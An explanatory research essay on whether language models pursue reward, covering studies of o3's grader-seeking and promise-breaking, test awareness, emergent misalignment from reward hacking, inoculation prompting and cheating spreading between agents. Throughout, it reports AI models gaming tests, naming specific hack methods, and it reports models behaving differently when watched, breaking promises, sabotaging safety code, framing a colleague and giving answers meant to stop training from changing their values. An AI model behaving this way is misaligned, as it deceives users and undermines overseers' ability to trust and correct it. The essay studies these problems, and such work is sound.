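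Turner states several limits of the argument. It covers only training methods that directly strengthen rewarded actions, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. He also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So people do seem to pursue reward to some extent. de Font Reaulx describes a related tension in theories of natural agents, where reward has to be both a simple innate teaching signal and the thing an agent tries to achieve, though perhaps nothing in a person is both.

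### Why a language model might aim at it anyway

The robot had no information about reward when its training began. A language model has already been trained on text about exams, software tests and reinforcement learning, so further training can strengthen thoughts about graders from the start. It also trains on many kinds of tasks. A good method for sorting lists helps with a few of them, while considering what the tests will check helps with nearly all. Turner mentions this possibility but points out that training also strengthens the skills for each task.

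Faulty graders add to the pressure on a model to pursue reward itself. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 have a test that rejects the correct answer. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 95, while one that works out what each test accepts scores 100, so training favours the second. With a perfect grader both would score 100, and training would not select against the second model's focus on the grader.

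OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that such reasoning did increase while the company's reasoning model o3 was being trained with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In tests of the model's conduct, the share of transcripts in which it remarked that its conduct was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grader. In one test where this happened, the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so the increase there was not just a result of writing more. Observed cases of successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training tasks throughout this period. The variety of tasks may therefore be enough to make a model think about graders, even if it rarely manages to exploit one.

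A model's writing about graders is weak evidence of the goals it pursues. It can discuss the grader and then ignore it, or act on an assumption it never writes down. In one test, the share of o3 transcripts that contained reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after safety training, and the model's rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for better reasons or had learned not to write its reasons down.

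### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for a causal test instead. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can hack without seeking reward, for instance if it has picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeking model may not hack if the grader rewards good work.

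To test this, Højmark and colleagues had to change what a model believes about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may take it for a test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, it recognised the set-up as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore trained models further on about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and textbooks for each preference, written as if the preference were an established fact. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no such behaviour to imitate.

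Changing one belief was not enough to tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. In a pilot experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, and adopted it because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law.

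So each model learned two conflicting preferences, and a second copy learned the reverse. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the language Python, and that users prefer loops. The other copy learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

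grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model influenced by neither preference has a gap of about zero, and one that follows users' preferences has a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training had worked least well on this version.

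The researchers then tested four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different points in the same stretch of training. The tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises, and nobody knows why.

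### The promise-breaking result

Quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

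| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing does little to explain the 87%. Nearly all the change came from telling the other copy that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may already have learned that graders reward finished tasks, since much of its training would have taught it that.

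The early checkpoint's baseline was also well above both of its figures, so even the documents in which the grader rewards finishing made that checkpoint more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents discuss honesty and promises at length. If the same thing happened in the late checkpoint, its 87% may be the result of a general push towards honesty roughly cancelling out a pull towards finishing the task. The gap between copies is more informative than either figure, because both copies read about honesty. Researchers could measure the general push separately by training a third copy on documents about honesty that don't mention a grader.

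The gap is hard to dismiss. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in one copy as in the other, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the difference between the copies was again small early in training and large later. The late checkpoint can evidently keep a promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. But its honesty depended on that belief, and its developers' wish for honesty was not enough to make it honest.

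### Training to hack and the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing software tests and allowed to learn to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller increase in Kimi is consistent with Redwood's earlier, independent judgment that Kimi had absorbed the hacking less thoroughly.

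The documents about comprehensions never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something broader than one trick. Whether hacking also leads to other kinds of misconduct is a separate question. A sudden rise in the grader gap during training might warn engineers that their grader is rewarding something they didn't intend, though nobody has yet tried using it this way.

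These results are tentative because the rise in o3 comes from a single training run and the tasks were mostly short. A model that shows no gap may be indifferent to the grader, or it may not have learned what the documents said. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, but the 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, suggests that the problem is not limited to unfinished models.

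These results count against the strongest form of Turner's argument. When grader and developer disagree, the late checkpoint often does what it thinks earns reward, which comes close to his definition of a reward optimizer. They don't refute his claim that agents won't value reward for its own sake, because a model might seek the grader's approval as a means to something else. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a possible case. In a training task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that it matched the answer key and would earn reward. It reasoned that training would penalise an honest answer, and it sometimes gave the answer it expected to score well, with an elaborate justification. A model could do this to prevent training from changing its values, without caring about the score itself.

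### What Fable 5.2 did when told about a test

In November 2026 a pseudonymous researcher ran a much simpler experiment on Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to elicit such shortcuts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

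The line did not forbid anything, unlike the explicit warnings that reduced cheating in Kouremetis's audit, so Fable 5.2 probably changed its behaviour because of what it inferred about the test. A reward-seeker would behave this way if it thought this benchmark penalised cheating. But the line could also have reminded a well-meaning model of what its developers want. We can't tell these explanations apart without a test in which the grader rewards something the developers don't want. The result also comes from only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. On an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws.

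Anthropic's audit does not settle the matter either. It found internal signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Even the direction of the effect is unclear. To find out, an auditor could repeat peralice's comparison across many situations, giving the model each one with and without signs of a test.

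### How the belief test differs from devaluation

In both the belief test and outcome devaluation, researchers change something the learner knows and then observe its behaviour without giving it any new reward, but the two tests change different things.

| Step | Devaluation in a rat | Belief test in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing the lever brings sugar | Output that the grader likes brings reward |
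| What the experimenter changes | How good sugar is | Which output the grader likes |
| What stays the same | The lever is still the way to get sugar | The grader's approval is worth as much as before |
| Test | The lever delivers nothing | The weights are fixed and no reward follows |
| Meaning of a change in behaviour | The rat was working for the sugar | The model was using its beliefs about the grader |

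The belief test is like convincing a rat that sugar now comes from the right lever instead of the left. If the rat switches levers, it is pursuing the sugar rather than pressing the left lever out of habit. The test doesn't show what the rat would do if it stopped wanting sugar.

The belief test has one advantage over devaluation in rats. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against the user, which separated the source of reward from the purpose it was meant to serve. Devaluing sugar doesn't separate the two, because a rat that wants sugar and a rat that wants its brain's response to sugar will both stop pressing when sugar makes them ill. A devaluation test for language models should separate reward's source from its purpose too.

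### A devaluation test for a language model

The simplest version would copy the two-lever, two-food experiment. Researchers would train a model on coding tasks, showing it a blue badge after a correct program that uses comprehensions and a green badge after one that uses loops. Both badges would bring the same reward. Half the tasks would accept only comprehensions and half only loops, so that the model practises both.

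The researchers would then use a card game, which has nothing to do with code, to make one badge unpleasant. Half the copies of the model would lose points for choosing cards with blue badges, and the other half for choosing cards with green ones. This replaces pairing food with illness. Finally, all the copies would write new programs in whichever style they liked, with no badges, no reward and no change to their weights. If the model works for badges, the copies that learned to avoid blue should use fewer comprehensions than the copies that learned to avoid green. If it has two habits, both groups should use comprehensions equally often.

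Before concluding that a model has a habit, the researchers would need to check that it avoids the devalued badge in other games, just as they would check that a rat refuses the sugar. They would also need to check that it still connects each style with the badge it earned. Testing copies with little, moderate and extensive training would show whether practice turns goals into habits in models too. The study of rats trained for two to 31 sessions shows why the copies with little training matter, since a model that hasn't yet connected styles with badges would also fail the test.

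Badges are only a sign of reward, so a second experiment would devalue the grader's score itself. From documents like those of Højmark and colleagues, all the models would learn that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other, with the styles swapped for half the models. Some models would also learn that developers use the scores to decide how to change the model, and others that developers now discard the scores. Both groups would learn that people still read the programs, because otherwise the second group might conclude that nobody was watching.

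If models side with the grader while its scores count and with users once they don't, they sought approval in order to influence training. If they follow the grader's preference either way, they may value approval for its own sake, or they may have a general habit of finding out what a grader likes and doing it. Crossing the two experiments would help distinguish these explanations, because a model whose preference for a badge survives devaluation is more likely to be acting from habit. After release, when the scores no longer count, a model with a habit of pleasing graders would probably keep doing so, whereas a model that wanted approval only for its effect on training would have no reason to.

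## How people exploit instructions and incentives

The o3 checkpoints had to choose between satisfying a grader and satisfying company leadership when the two conflicted. People often face a milder conflict, in which a parent or employer asks them to do something they don't want to do and refusing would get them into trouble. Many find a loophole that lets them do what the other person said but not what that person meant. The psychologist Tomer Ullman described an example to the science site BOLD. When he told his five-year-old son to put the phone down, the boy put it on the table and kept watching his video. The boy had followed the instruction but defeated its purpose, which is very close to reward hacking. Psychologists can check whether a child understood such an instruction by asking the child what the adult meant.

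### When people choose a loophole

A loophole lets people keep most of what they want with less trouble than refusing. Suppose that watching for longer is worth 5 to the boy, and that the trouble he faces is 8 if he refuses and 4 if he uses the loophole. Complying gives him 0, refusing −3 and the loophole 1, so he takes the loophole. If he had lost interest in the video, he would comply, and if refusing brought no trouble, he would refuse.

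In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that adults use loopholes most often with equals and with those who have power over them. They also expect a person to use a loophole when that person's goals conflict with the requester's and refusing would have bad consequences. In Russia in 1917, for example, officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a workers' march. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath.

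In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) gave 55 adults short stories in which a child complied with a parent, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and they thought the parent would find it funnier than compliance or refusal. In a pilot with 20 children, those aged about four to six put the difference in trouble at 0.61 points and those aged six to ten at 1.16. However, *Skirting the Sacred* reports that people judge a loophole as harshly as open refusal when it breaks a moral rule. In the example above, the loophole would then carry a penalty of 8, the same as refusal, and the boy would comply.

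*Learning Loopholes*, a later paper by the same group, reports four studies with 733 participants. In one, children predicted what a child in a story would do. According to Dinerstein's summary in *Following the Letter or Spirit*, they predicted compliance 90% of the time when the child wanted the same thing as the parent. When the two disagreed, they predicted compliance 46% of the time and split the rest evenly between loopholes and refusal.

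In the 2021 survey, parents reported that loopholes begin at five or six, peak at seven or eight and taper off at nine or ten. The 260 parents described 425 children and said that 60% of them used loopholes or had done so. The age of stopping is the least reliable figure because it can only come from the 62 children who had already stopped, which excludes those who carry on into their teens. In interviews reported in *Flirting with resistance*, a 13-year-old told to vacuum the living room did only the parts where people walked most, and a 12-year-old cleaned "the spots that are noticeable". Older children may have moved on to loopholes that their parents don't detect.

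### Comparisons with language models

*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to compare how people and language models handle loopholes. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, predicted that loopholes would cause less trouble than refusal, as people do. None reliably recognized loopholes as funny. When asked to invent loopholes, adults succeeded in 77.4% of their answers and GPT-3.5 in 59.9%. The real difference may have been smaller, because the adults saw three examples first and the models got only a definition.

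*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, gave examples to both children and models. Loopholes made up 45% of the answers from five- to nine-year-olds, and older children produced more of them. The best models, which did not include GPT-3.5, did about as well as the five-year-olds.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a chance to use a loophole themselves, whereas the tests above asked them about other people's loopholes. They told each model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings". Llama 3.1 70B gave away only one item in 318 of 480 trials with rings and other objects. In a separate multiple-choice question, it always answered correctly that the user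 wanted more than one.

These models are far behind current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what today's systems would do. The method is still useful because it separates what a model does from what it can work out about the request.

### Evasion or misunderstanding

Murthy, Parece and colleagues argue that a machine that games its instructions isn't using a loophole, because it never works out the intended meaning. They compare accusing it of cheating to calling a collapsed bridge lazy. Their argument is right for the cleaning robot, which has a number for fluid but no representation of a clean floor, but it no longer holds for every language model. The coding model trained by Beigi and colleagues wrote that its trick would pass the tests without solving the problem. If that text reflects what drove its behaviour, the model was using a loophole.

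Even if Llama correctly says that the user wanted several rings, it may have worked this out only when asked. A better test uses the same request but reverses the incentive. For example, one copy of a model might have to keep as many rings as it can, while another has to get rid of as many as it can.

| Kind of learner | Rings given when it should keep them | Rings given when it should get rid of them |
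|---|---|---|
| Always reads "some" as "at least one, so one" | 1 | 1 |
| Does what the user meant | A few | A few |
| Picks whichever reading suits its goal | 1 | Nearly all |

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test using an ambiguous rule in a card game. A card that was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'" earned 10 points, and any other card earned 90. For a black heart with an H, the score depends on how the reader groups the conditions. The researchers also swapped the two scores, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the stronger models scored above 50, but the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was still far from 100. In one transcript, Claude first read the rule as giving it 10 points, then looked for a reading that gave it 90.

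A model may pick the profitable reading without considering what the other person wanted. Researchers could test for this by adding the purpose of the request, for example that the user needs presents for six nieces. A model that had misunderstood should now give six rings, while one that was evading the request would have no reason to change. Çağatan and Zhao ran a similar test when they instructed the model to complete laps in the boat race. It then improved, which suggests that it had partly lacked information.

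In one respect, the models in Choi's study did not behave like people. Those that exploited the word "some" gave away one object whether they had 10 or 10,000, and whether it was cheap or expensive. In a separate set of stories, the models' use of loopholes did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate. A person would have little reason to hoard paper clips, and would be more careful with a boss. The models seem to have maximised the number they were told to maximise, without weighing the social consequences that make loopholes attractive to people. The goal also came from the researchers' instructions, so giving away only one object could be seen as obeying the developer against the user's interests.

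### Praise as a message

People who give rewards also expect the learner to work out what they mean. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. A path runs from the dog's starting tile at the bottom left, up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must avoid. After each step, the teacher can give anything from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

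Suppose a teacher is training a dog. The teacher praises every correct step, including any step out of the garden, scolds every wrong one, and gives the dog treats when it enters the house. A dog that goes straight home is praised for three steps, worth 0.5 each, and gets treats worth 1, for a total of 2.5. But after its first step up the path, the dog can also walk in a circle.

| Step | Feedback | Total for this circuit |
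|---|---|---|
| Up to the corner of the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, to the tile beside the house | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back onto the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each circuit earns 1 point and leaves the dog where it began, so a dog that maximises total reward never goes home. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, circling forever is worth 2.88 at the start, and going home is worth 2.08. The dog goes home, as the teacher wants, only if it discounts future rewards more heavily. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, going home is worth 1.00 and circling is worth 0.87.

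The praise for leaving the garden causes the trouble, because that step takes the dog further from the house. If the teacher instead gave +0.5 for every step closer to the house and −0.5 for every step further away, the dog would earn a total of zero for the circuit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. If each position has a score, adding the change in score to the learner's reward, with a correction for discounting, never alters which policy is best.

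Few people teach this way. In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps, and 36 of them created at least one circuit that a dog would want to repeat, judging by what they themselves thought dogs like. In a later experiment, 180 people trained learning algorithms that appeared on screen as dogs. The algorithms that treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct learned the whole task. Those that maximised reward learned to stay on the path but often circled instead of entering the house, and their teachers did not respond by cutting the praise. The algorithms that planned ahead to collect reward got slightly more of it than those that learned by trial and error.

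Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. Their best evidence is that teachers did not cut their praise. However, not everyone in the first experiment fitted the theory. Fifteen people clearly marked steps as right or wrong, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. These 16 may have been teaching the task in stages. In another experiment, the net reward for a six-step circuit had fallen to about zero by the time a dog had walked home perfectly for seven days in a row. So teachers do reduce praise once a learner has succeeded, but this doesn't help a learner that is still walking in circles.

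The algorithms that learned the whole task use Bayes' rule:

P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target policy) × P(target policy)

The learner infers which behaviour the teacher must want, given this feedback. This inference depends on a correct assumption about how people teach. If the learner treated praise for a backward step as a sign that the step was correct, the 16 people who rewarded any step onto the path would mislead it.

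When a language model is trained from human ratings, the reward model infers what raters prefer, but the language model only maximises the resulting score. If raters reward an assistant each time it finds and fixes a bug, they probably want working code, but a model that maximises the reward could earn more by writing bugs and then fixing them. Punishment has the same problem. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it carries a message. A reward maximiser would accept a small penalty whenever the punished behaviour earned more than the penalty took away.

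### When a promised award makes drawing less attractive

Reward can also change how much people like an activity. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon for drawing. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third got nothing. One to two weeks later, when the pens were back in the classroom and no award was offered, children who had drawn for the promised award spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% in the surprise group and 16.7% in the group without an award.

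Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't predict that children who agreed to draw for a certificate would later draw less than children who got nothing. If drawing is worth 1 for its own sake and the certificate adds 1, the value of drawing rises towards 2, then falls back towards 1 when the certificates stop. It should never fall below 1, its value without certificates. A learner that compares each reward with its recent average could drop below that level for a while, but a surprise certificate should then have much the same effect, and it didn't. Lepper and colleagues proposed that the children made an inference about themselves, because a child who had agreed to draw for a certificate had less reason to think that drawing was fun.

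Psychologists have argued for decades about how generally rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not reduce it overall. The only negative effect they found was minimal, and it occurred when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and measured how much people later chose to do the activity. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28, while praise raised it by 0.33. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that rewards did harm only when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and loosely tied to performance. For dull tasks, they found that rewards increased interest.

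The two sides therefore agree about conditions like those in the drawing experiment, and that praise usually helps. They disagree most about tangible rewards for doing well, which are the rewards most like those in AI training. Deci's group found that these rewards do harm, while Cameron's found no harm or even a benefit.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a language model. Researchers could pick a kind of task that the model tends to choose freely, then train two groups of copies with equal rewards for doing it well. The prompt would announce the scoring to only one of these groups. A third group would remain untrained. All the copies would then choose tasks freely, knowing that nobody would score them. Ordinary reinforcement should make both trained groups choose the task more often than the untrained copies. The result would resemble Lepper's only if the group with announced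 scoring chose it less often than either of the others.

The closest existing evidence is the promise-breaking test, in which o3's honesty came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather like a child who now draws only for certificates. But o3 had a belief about what the grader rewarded in both versions of the test, so they can't show how honest it would be if it expected no reward.

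## Whether one act of cheating leads to others

Rewarding a shortcut may have wider effects than the certificates in Lepper's experiment, which reduced children's interest in drawing. Some AI models that learn to fool their tests also start to deceive people and sabotage work in situations unrelated to tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others. A similar theory about people holds that small lies lead to larger ones.

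### From fooling tests to framing a colleague

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used either prompts or invented documents to tell models about three ways to fool a coding test: returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, ending the program before the tests run, and rewriting the test report. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training.

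The models learned to hack and also misbehaved on tests unrelated to the hacks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of attempts, tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, making safety training more varied, and telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the procedure with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one test, the model assists a trading firm. It reads in emails that the firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is found to have broken financial rules, and it can invent a violation.

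When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them. When the models knew the hacks only from documents, only the two Olmo models did. The smaller Olmo framed the manager in 65% of attempts in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. The larger Olmo did so in 25% and 15% of attempts in its two runs. Across these four runs, the average rate of misbehavior over all the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hacked when the prompt described how, but its other behavior hardly got worse.

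Hacking can lead to wider misconduct but often doesn't. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no wider misconduct, but the model it describes rarely hacked successfully, so there was little successful hacking that could have led to any.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

Anthropic's third remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model to cheat during training and remove the request before release. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts. The idea is that a model that cheats on request is only following instructions, so learning to cheat is less likely to make it dishonest in general.

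In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, then combined ten measures of misconduct, including blackmail and framing a colleague, into one score. In five runs without a protective prompt, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

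This works only if developers control the prompts in training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to protect the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. This seemed to change the model's view of hacking, since it defended hacking in debates and approved of its own hacks more than before. But after it learned to hack, its scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any unprotected run.

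Part of the increase came before any hacking, because the documents alone made the model more willing to use blackmail. But the groups still differed when the blackmail test was left out. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned from vast amounts of text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and that their documents were too few to undo this.

They then tested whether documents could create a new association instead. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it appealed to consequences much more often when it answered moral questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. These results come from a single model, and a larger or better set of documents might still protect the model.

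*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a marker that the model learns before it trains on harmful examples. But developers still have to attach the marker to those examples, and the method works less well than inoculation prompting.

### When the prompt changes

Inoculation often makes misconduct depend on a prompt but doesn't remove the misconduct. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked in nearly every attempt when the prompt included the inoculating sentence, and almost never without it. This result is good only if nothing else triggers the hacking.

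Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that sentences other than the one used for inoculation can also bring back the behaviour it suppressed. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When asked for their name in the answer format used in training, models without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation, which here meant adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. In those seven, adding the same sentence to the test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the name back in many answers.

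The problem may be milder in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculating sentence then produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the model had trained on another model's wrong answers. Similar but harmless sentences no longer had any effect after the model trained on its own answers.

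*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produced internal activity in the model similar to that during training. Similarity of internal activity was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning.

Africa and Holmes (2026) say in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used inoculation in some of the riskier training of Claude Opus 4.6. Any user could type an English inoculation prompt, so they replaced it with an invented token that nobody can type. They tested this on a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice. Typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time when the model had been inoculated in English, and 0.1% of the time when it had been inoculated with the token. The method also worked on reward hacking, but it failed on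 harassment and on agreeing with users' wrong answers. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

Wanted behaviour can also become tied to the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding clean examples without the prompt. Finding the right wording for the prompt is difficult too. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, Jose (2026) trained models on subtler hacks, such as code that looks like an honest attempt but falls back on memorised test answers. Simple permission to hack did not protect the models. A long prompt that closely resembled the one Jose had used to generate the hacks worked, though perhaps partly by reducing how much the models learned overall.

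### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Cheating can also spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with coding agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing special cases for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

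When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of the example, because Vaid did not randomly assign which teams saw a cheat. A problem that led one agent to cheat would probably have led its teammates to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the files, and a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

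The agents seem to have learned from the cheat both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so permission mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Honest programs always failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the agents' only example of code that passed.

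Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem. In the same conversation, 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The influence therefore mostly ended with the conversation, whereas a change in a model's weights would persist. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. No agent in these networks cheated on the next problem.

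Honest agents can reduce cheating if they warn others early. When agents could see one cheat that wasn't labelled as cheating, 61 of 80 cheated. A warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. In a separate test, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat had already been accepted.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found much weaker effects in 420 teams across seven models. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time when a scripted teammate said it had cheated, 55.7% when the teammate said it had reported its faulty test, and 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent. The rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 98.3% of the time after the confession and 45% after the honest message, while two Claude models never cheated and two other models nearly always did.

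The teammate also spoke only after every agent had run its tests once, when many had already cheated. It described a cheat without showing any code, so agents had less to copy than in Vaid's experiments. The confession affected how agents excused cheating more clearly than whether they cheated. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal practice after hearing the confession, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent.

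### Do people's lies grow?

The best-known evidence that one act of cheating leads to others comes from *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016). According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, participants repeatedly estimated how much money was in a jar of pennies, and in some conditions they could benefit from giving false estimates. Their self-serving lies grew over time, while the amygdala's response to them shrank. The more the response shrank from one decision to the next, the more dishonesty grew on the following decision.

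The scans show a correlation, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so they don't prove the usual interpretation that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it.

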